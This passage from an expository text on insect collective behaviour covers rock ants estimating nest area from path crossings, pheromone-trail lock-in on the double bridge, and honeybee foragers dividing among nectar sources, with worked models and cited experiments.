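The rule works most simply if the first trail is always the same length. If a scout instead walked until her trail reached the same density in every nest, she would lay 300 millimetres of trail in the small nest and 600 in the large one. A second walk of 300 millimetres would then cross the first trail 127 times in both nests, so the number of crossings would not depend on nest size.

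In *The accuracy of Buffon's needle*, Mugford, Mallon and Franks (2001) tracked individually painted scouts in nests of different sizes and found that the length of the first path did not vary with nest size. This supports the simplest version of the rule, which predicts a constant length, but does not prove it, because an ant that inspected every nest for a fixed time would show the same pattern whatever she was measuring.

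An ant could estimate area remarkably well from the paths she actually walked. Gigerenzer (2021) reports in *Embodied Heuristics* that halving the nest area multiplied the frequency of crossings by 1.96, very close to the factor of 2 in the formula. This ratio describes the information available to the ant, so it sets an upper limit on how well she could judge area by this method. She may use the information less efficiently.

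Buffon's needle is a notoriously slow way to estimate π, but an ant can tell nests apart this accurately with only a rough estimate of area. If crossings were independent, a count that averages 64 would typically be off by 8, or about 12 per cent, and reducing the error to 1 per cent would take around 10,000 crossings. Even so, a cut-off at 92 would confuse the 900- and 450-square-millimetre nests less than once in a thousand visits. If the smaller nest were five-eighths of the standard size, it would average 102 crossings, and the best cut-off would be wrong about once in fifty visits.

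Real crossings come in clusters, which makes a given count less reliable. But real scouts walk further than in the example, with medians of 726 millimetres on the first visit and 498 on the second, so they make more crossings. Mallon and Franks found that crossings accumulated at a nearly constant 1.2 per second, so a scout could estimate the rate from a second visit of almost any length.

### Robots and bunched trails

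The formula assumes that the paths spread over the whole floor, but scouts spend much of their time along the walls, perhaps checking for gaps that would make the nest hard to defend. Şahin and Franks varied how strongly their simulated robot kept to the walls. It reliably distinguished a standard nest from a half-size one when wall-following was weak, but when wall-following was strong the result could reverse, with the smaller nest giving fewer crossings. The robot went round the smaller nest more times, so its trails merged into a few thick bands, and each pass over a band counted as only one crossing.

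Ants seem to avoid the worst of this problem. Mallon and Franks counted similar numbers of crossings near the walls and in the middle (medians of 172 and 178), and first paths covered the central floor fairly evenly.

Şahin, Girgin and Uğur (2006), in *Area measurement of large closed regions with a mobile robot*, tested the method more widely, with 100 simulated measurements in each arena. Circles and squares of equal area gave almost the same crossing rate, except in the two smallest sizes, where trails merged. Rings, crosses, ellipses and partial barriers also made little difference. The researchers then sent a real robot, 12 centimetres across, twice through arenas of 1, 2 and 4 square metres, drawing each trail with a different colour of felt pen. They counted the crossings by hand, because the robot could not detect its own thin lines, and the counts clearly distinguished the three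 sizes. These experiments show that the geometry works for a simple machine with short-range senses, but they cannot show that ants use it.

The same researchers warn against applying the result to spaces divided into many rooms, like a house. A robot that enters one room may stay there for the whole visit, so its crossings would indicate only that room's area. Ants could have this problem too. The nests in the area experiments were open rectangles, but Hunt, O'Shea-Wheller and colleagues (2014), in *Ants show a leftward turning bias when exploring unknown nest sites*, describe natural rock cavities as partly maze-like.

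Rock ants also turn left more often than right when they enter an unfamiliar cavity, so a scout's second path may follow her first more closely than two random paths would. This bias leads to worse choices only if its effect on the crossing rate depends on the size or shape of the nest. If it changes the rate by the same proportion in every nest, a scout whose cut-off suits her own way of walking will still accept and reject the right ones.

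### Later evidence and other cavities

Later experiments have supported the preference for area more than the idea that scouts measure it from path crossings. Franks, Dornhaus and colleagues (2006), in *Decision making by small and large house-hunting ant colonies*, found that small and large colonies preferred almost the same floor area, one suited to a fully grown colony. A fixed response to the crossing rate would produce this result, since a scout would not have to know her colony's size, but so would any other fixed standard of area.

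Hunt, Franks and Baddeley (2020), in *The Bayesian superorganism*, still describe the crossing rule as one that biologists think rock ants use, and cite the 2000 paper for it rather than a newer test on live ants. They also found that rock ants exploring open ground outside the nest avoid places where nestmates have walked. If a scout inside a new nest also avoided her own trail, she would cross it less often than the formula predicts. The counts from the nest experiments suggest that she crosses it often, but nobody has shown that her second path is independent of her first.

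The rule also suits flat cracks better than other homes. *The cavity-dwelling ant Leptothorax curvispinosus uses nest geometry* (2001) reports that acorn ants choose compact cavities with high ceilings over thin crevices, but crossings on the floor don't measure ceiling height. Mallon and Franks suggest that honeybee scouts, which walk all over the inner walls of a cavity, might use a related method. Crossings on those walls would measure surface area, which is only a rough guide to volume. A cube-shaped cavity of 40 litres has about 0.7 square metres of inner surface, but a square column 20 centimetres wide with the same surface holds only 31 litres.

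## Pheromone trails, shortest paths and lock-in

Foragers of the Argentine ant and the black garden ant lay trails for one another, whereas a rock ant lays a trail inside a possible nest for her own use. Shared trails can lead a colony to the shorter of two paths without any ant measuring either one.

### The double bridge

Researchers in Brussels demonstrated this in the late 1980s with a bridge that split into two branches between the nest and the food. In *Self-organized shortcuts in the Argentine ant*, Goss, Aron and Deneubourg (1989) made one branch twice as long as the other.

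The first ants choose at random, so roughly half take each branch. They lay pheromone both on the way out and on the way home. Those on the short branch reach the food first. When they start back, the long branch has no pheromone at the food end, because the ants on it have not arrived yet. Most of the early ants therefore return by the short branch and mark it a second time. When the others arrive, the short branch already has the stronger trail, and some of them follow it back to the nest. The short branch also gains the stronger trail at the nest end, and in most trials nearly all the traffic ends up on it.

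Jean-Louis Deneubourg and his co-workers reported in 1990 that when the branches are equally long, traffic is even at first, but one branch gets slightly more ants by chance and ends up with most of them. The branch the ants settle on varies from trial to trial.

### From trail strength to a choice

Deneubourg's group described each ant's decision with a choice function. The probability that the next ant takes branch A is

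P(A) = (k + A)ⁿ / [(k + A)ⁿ + (k + B)ⁿ]

where A and B are the numbers of ants that have already used each branch, a stand-in for the pheromone on it. The constant k sets how much traffic a trail needs before it has much effect, and n sets how sharply ants respond to a difference between trails. Values of about 20 for k and 2 for n fit Argentine ants. If 30 ants have used A and 10 have used B, the next ant takes A with probability

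50² / (50² + 30²) = 2,500 / 3,400 = 0.74

Whether this produces a collective choice depends on n. The table gives the probability that the next ant takes A when A has carried three-quarters of the traffic so far, for k = 20.

| Earlier passages, A and B | Share on A so far | Next ant takes A, n = 1 | Next ant takes A, n = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 10 | 75% | 63% | 74% |
| 300 and 100 | 75% | 73% | 88% |
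| 3,000 and 1,000 | 75% | 75% | 90% |

When n is 1, the probability that the next ant takes A never exceeds A's share of the traffic so far, so a chance lead does not grow. When n is 2, the probability exceeds that share once the trails are strong enough, and each ant then tends to widen the lead.

*Optimality of Collective Choices* (Nicolis, Detrain and colleagues, 2003) uses the same function with amounts of pheromone instead of passages, and adds evaporation. Its equations imply that a tie between two equal trails becomes unstable once each holds more pheromone than k/(n − 1). This threshold is k when n = 2, but when n = 1 no amount of pheromone makes the tie unstable, so the ants stay evenly divided.

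### When the better option comes late

In this account, the colony comes to favor the short branch because ants that take it finish first. Once traffic is steady, a branch gains pheromone in proportion to the number of ants that enter it, regardless of its length. Ants that choose by trail strength alone have no other information about length, so a short branch that opens late loses its only advantage.

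Goss's group tested this by giving Argentine ants only the long branch and adding the short one after 30 minutes. The colonies mostly stayed on the long branch. According to the choice function, if 300 ants have used the long branch and none the short one, the next ant takes the short branch with a probability of about 1 in 257. Most of those 300 ants were following the trail, so the trail's strength is weak evidence that the path is good, much as in an informational cascade.

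The same failure can occur when food sources differ in quality. When a black garden ant colony is offered a poor and a rich feeder at the same time, it usually concentrates on the rich one, because ants lay more pheromone after visiting better food. But *Negative Feedback Enables Fast and Flexible Collective Decision-Making in Ants* (Grüter, Schürch and colleagues, 2012) cites an experiment by Beckers and co-workers in which colonies already using a poor feeder failed to switch to a rich one that became available later.

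### U-turns, errors and evaporation

Ants sometimes turn back partway along a branch. Beckers, Deneubourg and Goss (1992), in *Trails and U-turns in the selection of a path by the ant Lasius niger*, compared mathematical models with experiments in which colonies reliably chose the shorter of two paths. U-turns contributed much more to this choice than trail laying in both directions did. The proportion of ants that turned back depended on the path's length and shape and on the strength of the trail.

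U-turns give a colony information about a path, independent of which branch opened first. Suppose 90 of every 100 ants enter an established long branch, and half of them turn back and cross by the short one. The short branch then gets 55 crossings and the long branch 45. If ants turn back less often on a strong trail, switching to the short branch gets harder the longer the colony has been using the long one.

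Garnier, Guérécheau and colleagues found in *Path selection and foraging efficiency in Argentine ant transport networks* that Argentine ants prefer the branch that deviates least from their current direction, and are more likely to make a U-turn after a sharper turn. Whether a colony finds a short path therefore depends partly on the angles of the junctions, so results from one bridge design may not generalize to others.

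Some ants also lose the trail or take the wrong branch. Jeanson and colleagues describe Deneubourg's argument that such errors could be useful, because a lost ant may find better food or a shorter path. Too few errors would leave the colony unaware of alternatives and too many would waste foragers, so the best error rate could lie in between. In the choice function, a larger k makes ants more likely to take the less-used branch. With 300 passages on one branch and none on the other, raising k from 20 to 100 raises the chance of taking the unused branch from 1 in 257 to 1 in 17. Even when an ant finds a better option, its new trail still has to compete with the old one.

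Evaporation weakens the old trail, but the ants using it keep renewing it. Pheromone lasts about 30 minutes on average in Argentine ants and at least 40 to 60 minutes in black garden ants. If traffic is steady, the amount of pheromone on a trail levels off when evaporation removes it as fast as ants add it. Doubling the evaporation rate halves that level and leaves the colony less firmly committed, but does not by itself clear a busy trail.

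Evaporation has a larger effect when the options differ in distance. In *Walk this way*, a 2024 simulation study, a colony with one near and one distant food source first forms trails to both. The trail to the distant source gets fewer visits and fades, and eventually all the ants use the other trail. When the two sources are equally far away, both trails persist, unlike in the double bridge with equal branches. The outcome with equal distances therefore depends on how a model represents the ants' response to pheromone.

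Grüter and colleagues note that Pharaoh's ants also put a repellent pheromone on unprofitable branches, which can counteract an attractive trail that has not yet evaporated. The big-headed ant, *Pheidole megacephala*, seems to combine a short-lived foraging pheromone with a longer-lasting one that ants lay while exploring. When a food source disappears, its foraging trail soon fades, but the exploration marks remain and help foragers move to other parts of the area.

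### Crowding at the food

Laboratory feeders usually have room for every ant that arrives, but natural food sources often do not. Grüter's group tested whether this difference matters, using six black garden ant colonies of 2,400 to 4,700 workers. Each colony had a T-shaped path with a sugar feeder at the end of each arm. The ants drank through one-millimetre holes that each had space for up to eight of them, so the researchers could control crowding by changing the number of holes.

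When both feeders had one hole, the ants divided almost equally. The feeder that was ahead after five minutes had on average 51 per cent of the ants over the two-hour trial. That share rose to 59 per cent with three holes per feeder, 62 per cent with nine and 63 per cent with 27. In 11 of the 12 trials with nine or 27 holes, the feeder that was ahead after five minutes also had more ants on average over the whole trial.

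The researchers added a second feeder 15 minutes after ants had begun using the first. The new feeder contained the same sugar solution but had three times as many holes. When the first feeder had one hole and the second had three, most foragers had moved to the second within ten minutes on average. When the first had nine holes and the second had 27, the colonies stayed mainly at the first for the full 90 minutes.

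The switch was too fast for evaporation to explain. Ants that failed to get a drink were about 3.2 times as likely as successful ones to walk on towards the other feeder, where they could feed and start a new trail. In a simulation with 500 ants, the new feeder had more visitors than the old one about three and a half minutes after it opened, but its branch did not have more pheromone than the old branch until over four minutes later. Simulated colonies switched even when pheromone never evaporated, although faster evaporation sped up the switch.

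The colonies that stayed at the nine-hole feeder may have lost very little. It had room for about 72 ants at once, and in the equal-feeder trials the ratio of empty to full ants leaving did not differ significantly between nine holes and 27. Extra holes help only if ants are queuing. Crowding therefore loosens lock-in mainly when the old source has become poor for newly arriving ants. It would not help a colony that had plenty of room at a feeder with dilute sugar to switch to a richer one nearby. Distance also limits switching. In the simulation, 500 ants no longer switched when the feeders were about two metres apart, because too few of the ants that couldn't feed at the first feeder found the second.

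Crowding can spread ants between paths as well as between feeders. Dussutour and colleagues (2004), in *Optimal traffic organisation in ants under crowded conditions*, describe a balance between forces that draw ants together and forces that disperse them. Black garden ants use the two branches of a bridge more evenly when it is crowded.

Rich food has a similar effect for a different reason. *Symmetry breaking in mass-recruiting ants* reports a weaker bias towards one of two equal sources when the food is high quality. More ants lay pheromone on both branches, so each deposit makes a smaller proportional difference. In the choice function, 30 passages against 10 gives branch A a probability of 0.74, but 130 against 110 gives only 0.57. The equations still predict that a tie between two strong trails eventually breaks, so the ants in these trials may just have been slower to settle on one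 source.

### Leading nestmates in person

In the Brussels experiments, pavement ants (*Tetramorium caespitum*) could switch to a richer food source that appeared late. These ants lay trails but also guide small groups to food. Followers stay with their guide however much pheromone lies on the other path, so they can reach the new source without a strong trail.

Guidance makes recruitment more nearly proportional to the number of recruiters, which corresponds to an n close to 1. Grüter and colleagues give a similar reason why honeybee colonies, whose foragers recruit by dancing, can reallocate bees to better flowers. But guidance is slower than a trail, and it makes a colony less able to concentrate on one of two equal options.

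### A maze that changed

In *Optimisation in a natural system*, Reid, Sumpter and Beekman (2011) challenged the view that trail-laying ants are inflexible, which came from the ants' failures on the double bridge. They gave Argentine ants a much harder problem and then changed it.

They based their maze on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves discs of different sizes between three rods. Drawing every position as a junction and every legal move as a path turns the puzzle into a network, in which the best solution is the shortest route. The maze was a metre long and had 32,768 paths from nest to food that an ant could follow without turning back. Its two shortest paths, each 108 centimetres long, ran along the outer edges.

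The researchers tested 30 colonies of 500 workers and 30 of 1,000. Half of each group could explore the maze for at least two hours before food appeared. After an hour with food, about 93 per cent of the colonies with a clear trail were using a shortest path, except among the small colonies that had not explored the maze beforehand, where 43 per cent were. The researchers then blocked a shortest path the ants were using. An hour later, at least 90 per cent of the colonies that had explored the maze beforehand were using the remaining shortest path, compared with 73 to 79 per cent of the others.

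The ants could have found the shortest paths by following edges rather than by selecting for length, since Argentine ants also built trails near the edges of an open maze without the puzzle's barriers. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with 24 colonies of 1,000 workers, but after an hour they blocked both edge routes and opened a bridge through the middle. At the end, seven colonies with earlier access and seven without it still had clear trails; some of the others had eaten enough and stopped foraging. All seven with earlier access and six of the seven without it were using a shortest path, even though it went against their preference for edges.

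The ants recovered by first building a zigzag trail from the blockage across the maze to the open bridge. Traffic then shifted to more direct paths, and the zigzag trail evaporated. Ants that met the blockage searched nearby for a way round it, whereas the choice function would suggest that they follow the strong trail back the way they had come. Reid and colleagues suspect that some internal sense of direction kept them heading towards the food.

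The maze experiment is good evidence that Argentine ants can repair a broken route, but it doesn't contradict the double-bridge result. The researchers blocked the path the ants were using, whereas on the double bridge the old path still led to the food after the short branch opened. A direct test would leave the old route through the maze open and add a shorter one.

### How much pheromone to lay

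Trail strength affects how well a colony chooses even when all the options are available from the start. Nicolis and colleagues examined this by simulating individual ants choosing between trails to a rich and a poor source, with 30,000 runs for each setting. They set n = 2 and k = 6, with pheromone lasting 40 minutes on average, and measured success as the average share of ants on the trail to the richer source.

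For a given colony size and difference between the sources, success peaks at an intermediate amount of pheromone per trip. Suppose the first ant finds the poorer source. If she lays 20 units, the next ant has a 95 per cent chance of following her trail, and the colony may commit to that source before any ant has found the richer one. If she lays 0.6 units, the chance is only 55 per cent, so the richer source still has a fair chance of attracting later ants.

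When ants lay very little pheromone, their trails can be too weak to magnify the difference between two food sources. In a large colony whose ants lay 0.02 units per trip for the richer source and 0.015 for the poorer, the equations settle with only about 58 per cent of ants on the trail to the richer source.

The best amount of pheromone to lay per trip depends on colony size, which the model represents by the rate at which ants leave the nest. When ants lay three-quarters as much per trip for the poorer source as for the richer one, the best amount for the richer source falls from 5.35 units in the smallest colonies to 0.6 in the largest. Large colonies also choose better than small ones when each uses its best amount.

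In simulations by Nicolis and colleagues, colonies chose the richer food source more often when many ants each laid a little pheromone than when a few ants each laid a lot, even though the total rate of laying was the same. With many ants contributing, any single ant's early choice had little influence. Equations that leave out chance give the same result however the ants divide the laying. Black garden ants behave roughly like the more successful simulated colonies. Close to 90 per cent of foragers lay pheromone when recruitment begins, and fewer do so later, when the choice is largely settled.

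With one source twice as good as the other, the simulated colonies did best with n between 1.9 and 2.6, and experiments with black garden ants give a value of about 2. This match is weak evidence that evolution has tuned the ants' response. The best value of n rises when fewer ants leave the nest, so the simulated range holds only for the colony size in that simulation, and the criterion considers only how well colonies choose the richer of two sources.

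### Where the trail rule works well

These optimal amounts also assume that both sources are available from the start. If the colony finds one source much earlier than the other, the same amounts lock it onto that source. In the model's largest colonies, for example, ants lay 0.6 units of pheromone for the richer source and 0.45 for the poorer. If the poorer source's trail is already at full strength when the richer source appears, the model predicts that only about one ant in 300 will end up using the new trail.

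Laying less pheromone would remove the trap but make switching slow. With 0.1 and 0.075 units per trip in the same equations, 94 per cent of the ants eventually use the trail to the richer source. But if the trail to the poorer source were already established, it would take roughly nine hours for half of the ants to switch, and many food sources would be gone by then.

A colony that relies on trail strength can thus come close to the best choice when the options appear at about the same time and last long enough for trails to form. It can do badly when a better option appears after it has committed to another, even if the difference is large, because almost no ants try the new option. Staying with one food source does have some value, since a colony can defend one source against competitors more easily than several.

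Wild colonies may rarely face the worst case. Much of the sugar ants collect is honeydew, a liquid that aphids excrete, and a patch of aphids produces a limited amount. Grüter and colleagues cite field observations in which each extra ant reduced the others' rate of energy gain, and foragers spread across patches according to how much honeydew each patch produced. Part of the lock-in seen in laboratories may therefore occur because the feeders never run short.

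## Dividing foragers among nectar sources

A colony collecting nectar, unlike a swarm choosing a nest, can split its workers among several options. Each flower patch yields a limited amount of nectar, and patches open, run dry and refill while the bees are using them, so the colony has to keep changing how it divides its foragers.

Choosing a nest and dividing foragers call for different behaviour when the options are equal. Swarms with two identical nest boxes settled on one of them. In one experiment in *Fearful Foragers*, honeybee colonies sent equal numbers of foragers to two safe feeders and fewer to a third with a small hornet. The colonies had recruited about three times as many foragers as the researchers had trained, so the even split resulted mostly from the bees' own recruitment.

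This is partly because each feeder gains recruits only in proportion to its share of the dances, so a chance lead does not keep growing as it can on an ant trail.

### Two feeders that swapped quality

In 1991, Seeley, Scott Camazine and James Sneyd published the main test of how a colony revises its division of foragers. De Vries and Biesmeijer describe the set-up in *Modelling collective foraging by means of individual behaviour rules in honey-bees* (1998). Two feeders stood 400 metres from the hive, one to the north and one to the south. Seeley's team trained 12 bees to the north feeder and 15 to the south one, and the colony recruited the other foragers. The table gives the sugar concentrations in moles of sucrose per litre.

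| Feeder | 19 June, morning | 19 June, afternoon | 20 June, morning | 20 June, afternoon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 1.00 | 2.50 | 2.50 | 0.75 |
| South | 2.50 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 2.50 |

The strongest solution holds about 860 grams of sugar per litre and the weakest about 260. On the first morning, the researchers gave the north feeder a 1.00 mol/L solution instead of 0.75 mol/L so that its 12 bees would not desert it completely.

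Every half-hour, the researchers counted the different bees that had visited each feeder. Foragers built up at the south feeder during the first morning, while it was richer. Within half an hour of the swap at noon, the count there dropped sharply, and the north feeder became busier during the afternoon. Seeley later told de Vries and Biesmeijer that observers may have missed some visitors just after the swap, when bees landed only briefly, so the first drop may look steeper than it was. Counting error is a much less plausible explanation for the reversal over the whole afternoon.

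### Dance, return or leave

*Collective Intelligence in Insect Colonies by Means of Self-Organization* (Camazine, 1994) explains the reversal with a few rules. After a forager returns to the hive and hands her nectar to a food-storer bee, she can abandon her source, dance for it before flying back, or fly back without dancing. The better her source, the more likely she is to dance for it and the less likely to abandon it. She judges only the source she has just visited.

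A bee that abandons her source goes to the dance floor and follows a dancer. If there are two sources, A and B, the chance that she ends up with A is roughly

P(A) = D_A t_A / (D_A t_A + D_B t_B)

where D is the number of bees from each source in the dance area and t is the fraction of their time there that they spend dancing. Suppose 30 bees from A dance half the time and 10 bees from B dance a tenth of the time. A then has 15 parts of the dancing to B's one, and gets 94 per cent of the recruits. No bee has compared the two sources. The poorer one simply loses foragers faster and replaces them more slowly.

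*A model of collective nectar source selection by honey bees* (Camazine and Sneyd, 1991) expresses these rules as differential equations whose solutions agree closely with the experiment. *BEEHAVE*, a simulation of a whole honeybee colony, also reproduces the timing and speed of the switch between feeders.

This agreement is weaker evidence about individual bees than it seems. De Vries and Biesmeijer built a simulation in which every bee followed explicit rules, mostly taken from Seeley's observations. Their first versions failed because, on the first day, the simulated south feeder did not lose visitors straight after the swap. They fixed this by assuming that a bee needs several visits before she can reliably find a feeder again.

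The second morning was harder to simulate. In the real experiment, visits to the south feeder rose even though it now held the weak solution, but in the simulation they did not. The simulation reproduced the rise only once its bees could remember how good a source had been at its best and at what time of day they had found it, and returned at that hour to check. De Vries and Biesmeijer point out that quite different sets of rules can produce similar traffic at the feeders, so each rule needs to be tested separately.

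In *When Is Self-Organization Used in Biological Systems?*, Seeley (2002) objects more generally to the assumption that the members of a self-organized group must be simple. He counts 17 signals and 34 other cues that workers respond to inside the hive.

How readily bees abandon a poor source strongly affects how a colony divides its foragers. The simulation by de Vries and Biesmeijer gave the best match when a bee had a 7 per cent chance of abandoning the weakest solution after each trip. At that rate, about half of a group would leave within ten trips. When the simulated bees never gave up, few were free to move to the north feeder after it became rich. When the chance was 20 per cent, nearly all the bees at the north feeder had left before noon, and recruitment there was very slow in the afternoon because hardly any remained to advertise it. The few bees that keep visiting a poor source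 waste some effort, but the colony relies on them to notice if it improves.

Because each bee judges her own source in absolute terms, a colony can also be slow to leave a good source for a better one. In the 1991 observations, bees did not abandon a solution of 1.5 moles per litre, so De Vries and Biesmeijer had their simulated bees stay with it too. When they set the poorer feeder to that strength, many foragers remained there after the other feeder rose to 2.5. The workforce was only 200 bees, so few were left to be recruited to the better feeder.

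### Waiting to unload

A forager also gets some information about the colony from how long she has to search for a food-storer bee to take her nectar. Bee Culture's *A Closer Look* summarizes a study by Seeley and Craig Tovey, who found that this search time accurately reflects the balance between collecting nectar and processing it. If foragers bring in nectar faster and processing capacity stays the same, free storers become scarcer in the unloading area. A forager has to try four bees on average when one bee in four there is a free storer, and ten when only one in ten is.

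Ratnieks and Anderson (1999), in *Task Partitioning in Insect Societies. II*, describe how a forager's wait to unload her nectar affects what she does next. After a short wait, she is more likely to perform a waggle dance, which recruits foragers. After a long wait, she is more likely to perform a tremble dance, which recruits more bees to receive nectar. After an intermediate wait, she usually does neither.

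When a rich patch comes into bloom and its foragers crowd the unloading area, bees from every patch wait longer to unload. Bees then stop dancing for the poorer patches, even though those patches haven't changed and no single forager has compared them with the rich one. When nectar is scarce, the same patches may be worth advertising again.

A single wait is a noisy measure of the balance between foragers and receivers. In simulations by Ratnieks and Anderson, even when the two groups' capacities for work matched exactly, a forager had no wait on half her trips and waits of very different lengths on the rest. A 2 per cent shortfall in foraging effort was hard to tell from a perfect balance. With a 20 per cent shortfall, the foragers never waited, while the receivers often waited a long time.

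A long wait is therefore good evidence that a bee's own group is too large, but an immediate transfer is weak evidence, since it happens half the time even in a balanced colony. Five immediate transfers in a row are more informative, because they would happen only about 3 per cent of the time in such a colony. Averaging over four trips also halves the typical error. A real forager often divides one load among several receivers, and Ratnieks and Anderson suggest that this gives her a better estimate without extra trips. Their explanation for this otherwise puzzling habit is plausible, though the support for it comes from simulation.

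### Equal returns and the largest total

The feeder experiment shows that a colony can follow the better source. It does not show whether the colony divides its foragers in the best way among real flowers, where each bee gets less nectar as more bees visit.

In an example with invented numbers, 80 foragers split between two patches. Each of the n₁ bees at the rich patch brings home 10 − 0.1n₁ units of sugar an hour, and each of the n₂ bees at the poor patch brings home 6 − 0.05n₂. The table compares two ways of dividing the bees.

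| Bees on rich and poor patch | Return per bee | Change in total from one more bee | Colony's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 53 and 27 | 4.7 and 4.7 | −0.7 and +3.3 | 373 |
| 40 and 40 | 6 and 4 | +2 and +2 | 400 |

In the first row, every bee does equally well and none could do better by moving, but the colony collects less than it could. One more bee on the rich patch would bring home about 4.7 units but reduce the intake of the 53 bees already there by 0.1 each, or 5.3 in all. The colony's total is greatest when the marginal returns are equal, that is, when one more bee would add the same amount to the total at either patch. This happens with 40 bees on each patch, where each bee on the rich patch brings home 50% more than each bee on the other.

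Which division would the bees' rules produce? John Bartholdi, Seeley and two colleagues took up the pattern of forager allocation and its effectiveness in a 1993 paper. A simplified version of Camazine's rules is enough to show where the difficulty lies. Let a be the rate at which a forager abandons her patch, d the time she spends dancing for it, and r the number of recruits who join a patch each hour. The number of bees on the rich patch stops changing when departures equal arrivals:

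a₁n₁ = r × d₁n₁ / (d₁n₁ + d₂n₂)

The same holds for the poor patch with the subscripts exchanged. Dividing one equation by the other cancels the numbers of bees and leaves

a₁/d₁ = a₂/d₂

A forager leaves more readily and dances less as her own return falls. If all bees respond in the same way, the two ratios can match only when the returns match, so the colony settles at about 53 and 27. To reach 40 and 40, foragers on the rich patch would have to respond to how much they reduce one another's intake as well as to their own returns, and the rules give them no way to measure that reduction. The unloading wait doesn't help, since bees from both patches join the same queue.

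Seeley argues that a group without central control can miss the best overall solution because its members respond to local conditions. He also argues that a bee colony has no communication network that could carry all the relevant information to one decision-maker, so it may be unfair to compare the colony with a planner who knows how quickly each patch gets crowded.

The loss in the example is about 7 per cent. With 30 foragers, there are too few to equalize returns, so all of them go to the rich patch and the loss is about 3 per cent. If both patches yielded 10 units to the first bee and differed only in how quickly they became crowded, equal returns and equal marginal returns would give the same division, with no loss. A colony following these rules could reasonably be called near-optimal in many landscapes, but the size of the loss depends on the flowers.

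The 1991 experiment cannot show whether a colony moves towards equal returns or the largest total, because it varied sugar concentration and not the rate at which returns fall with crowding. An experimenter could test this by setting each feeder's flow so that returns fell at a known rate. The derivation also assumes that some bees keep leaving both sources. If both are so good that no bees leave, the division depends on which source recruited first.

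### When the flowers change

The best division for fixed conditions may be a poor one an hour later. Bidari, Peleg and Kilpatrick (2019), in *Social inhibition maintains adaptivity and consensus of foraging honeybee swarms*, modeled feeders that changed quality at regular intervals. With a single feeder and no inhibition between bees, the share of the workforce feeding there, u, follows

du/dt = (1 − u)(α + βu) − γu

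where α is the feeder's quality, β the rate of recruitment and γ the rate of abandonment. When the feeder runs dry, α drops to zero. If recruitment is then stronger than abandonment, a share of 1 − γ/β keeps visiting the empty feeder. With β twice as large as γ, that is half the workforce. In the settings Bidari and colleagues examined for a single feeder, the best strategy used no recruitment at all.

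This result depends heavily on two assumptions. Recruitment in the model is equally strong whether or not the feeder holds food, whereas real foragers dance less as their source gets worse. Bees in the model also find the feeder easily without help. At a quality of 2, an uncommitted bee takes half a minute on average, so she has little need of a dance. The model illustrates the danger of recruiting bees to a source that has failed, but it is a poor guide to how useful dancing is in general.

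With two feeders, a colony needs both a large share of its foragers at the better one and a quick response when the feeders swap. Let ū be the share that eventually gathers at the better feeder and λ the rate at which the colony approaches it. When nearly all foragers are at one feeder or the other, the average share at the better feeder over an interval T is about

ū + (1 − 2ū)(1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

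Which of two colonies forages better can depend on how often the better nectar source changes. For example, one colony might eventually get 90 per cent of its foragers to the better feeder but respond slowly (λ = 0.02 per minute), while another gets only 70 per cent there but responds five times as fast. If the feeders swap every 100 minutes, the slow colony averages 55 per cent at the better feeder and the fast one 66 per cent. If they swap every 1,000 minutes, the slow colony averages 86 per cent and the fast one 70 per cent.

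Bidari and colleagues compared four ways in which foragers might discourage one another. Direct switching usually brought in the most food, because bees converted to the better feeder immediately resumed foraging. Strong stop signals between bees committed to different feeders could trap a colony at the feeder that used to be better, much like lock-in on an ant trail. Researchers don't yet know whether real foragers switch directly when conditions change.

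Experiments have also cast doubt on how much the waggle dance helps. Bidari and colleagues cite Boris Granovskiy and co-workers (2012), who found that recruitment by dancing was unimportant for keeping up with changes in food. Inspector bees, which revisit sources they already know and can draw others away from the previously dominant one, mattered more. In 2019 Robbie I'Anson Price and co-workers reported that honeybees foraged more successfully without the dance language in challenging environments. Bidari and colleagues take this to mean that when food is poor and changeable, bees do better to search for themselves than to wait for recruitment.

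The time recruits need to find a source after following a dance may explain much of this. In observations that de Vries and Biesmeijer cite, recruits made an average of 4.8 search trips of about 17 minutes each before they found the advertised target, a total of about 80 minutes. A short-lived patch may have nothing left by then. An inspector already knows the way and can be feeding within minutes of a source's recovery. Dancing is more useful when a patch is rich, lasts for days and is hard to find by chance, because the first recruits then have time to make up for the time they spent searching and to advertise the patch themselves.

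## Natural selection as the optimizer

No insect works out how many scouts should make a quorum, how quickly dances should fade or how much pheromone to lay. If these settings suit a colony's needs, natural selection is the obvious explanation. The argument goes as follows:

1. Colonies differ in their settings, and daughter colonies inherit part of the difference.
2. The settings affect how quickly and accurately a colony decides.
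3. Colonies that decide better survive longer or produce more daughter colonies.
4. Selection has therefore moved the settings towards good values over many generations.

The link between settings and decisions has the strongest support, including experiments in which rock ants lowered their quorum in harsh conditions. The evidence that colonies inherit their settings is much weaker.

### Inherited differences

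Selection changes a trait only if offspring resemble their parents. Breeders write this as

R = h²S

where S is the difference between the parents' average and the whole population's average, h² is the heritability (the share of that difference that offspring inherit) and R is the change from one generation to the next. Suppose the colonies that leave daughters have quorums two bees above average. With a heritability of 0.2, the average quorum rises by 0.4 of a bee per generation. With a heritability of zero it does not move, however many colonies die in bad nests.

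The nearest evidence comes from comparing species. Pratt used an agent-based model to estimate the behavioral settings of *Temnothorax curvispinosus* and found that they differed significantly from those of *T. albipennis*, which may put more emphasis on moving quickly. If these differences are inherited, the species' ancestors must have varied in ways that selection or chance could act on. But the two species also live in different habitats, which could affect their behavior. Robinson's group found that ants that switched nests in one emigration tended to do so in the next. This shows that individuals differ consistently, but age or experience could explain the differences as well as genes could.

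A direct test would be to measure the quorum in many colonies, breed from those with the highest and lowest quorums, and check whether the daughter colonies differed in the same direction.

### What a good nest is worth

Seeley's records of wild colonies near Ithaca, New York, allow a rough estimate of how strongly selection could act on nest choice. About 97 per cent of colonies survived the summer, and 87 per cent changed queens each summer, probably because they had swarmed. Winter survival was 23 per cent for new colonies and 84 per cent for established ones. Of 100 established colonies, about 81 are still alive a year later, and their 87 swarms add about 19 surviving colonies, so the population roughly replaces itself.

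Suppose an inherited trait made swarms choose slightly better, raising their first-winter survival from 23 to 25 per cent. Colonies with the trait would gain nearly two extra colonies per hundred each year. If daughter colonies always inherited it, the trait would spread from 1 per cent of colonies to half of them in under 300 years. Real inheritance is more complicated because a queen's mates also contribute genes, but even a small improvement in nest choice could matter a great deal.

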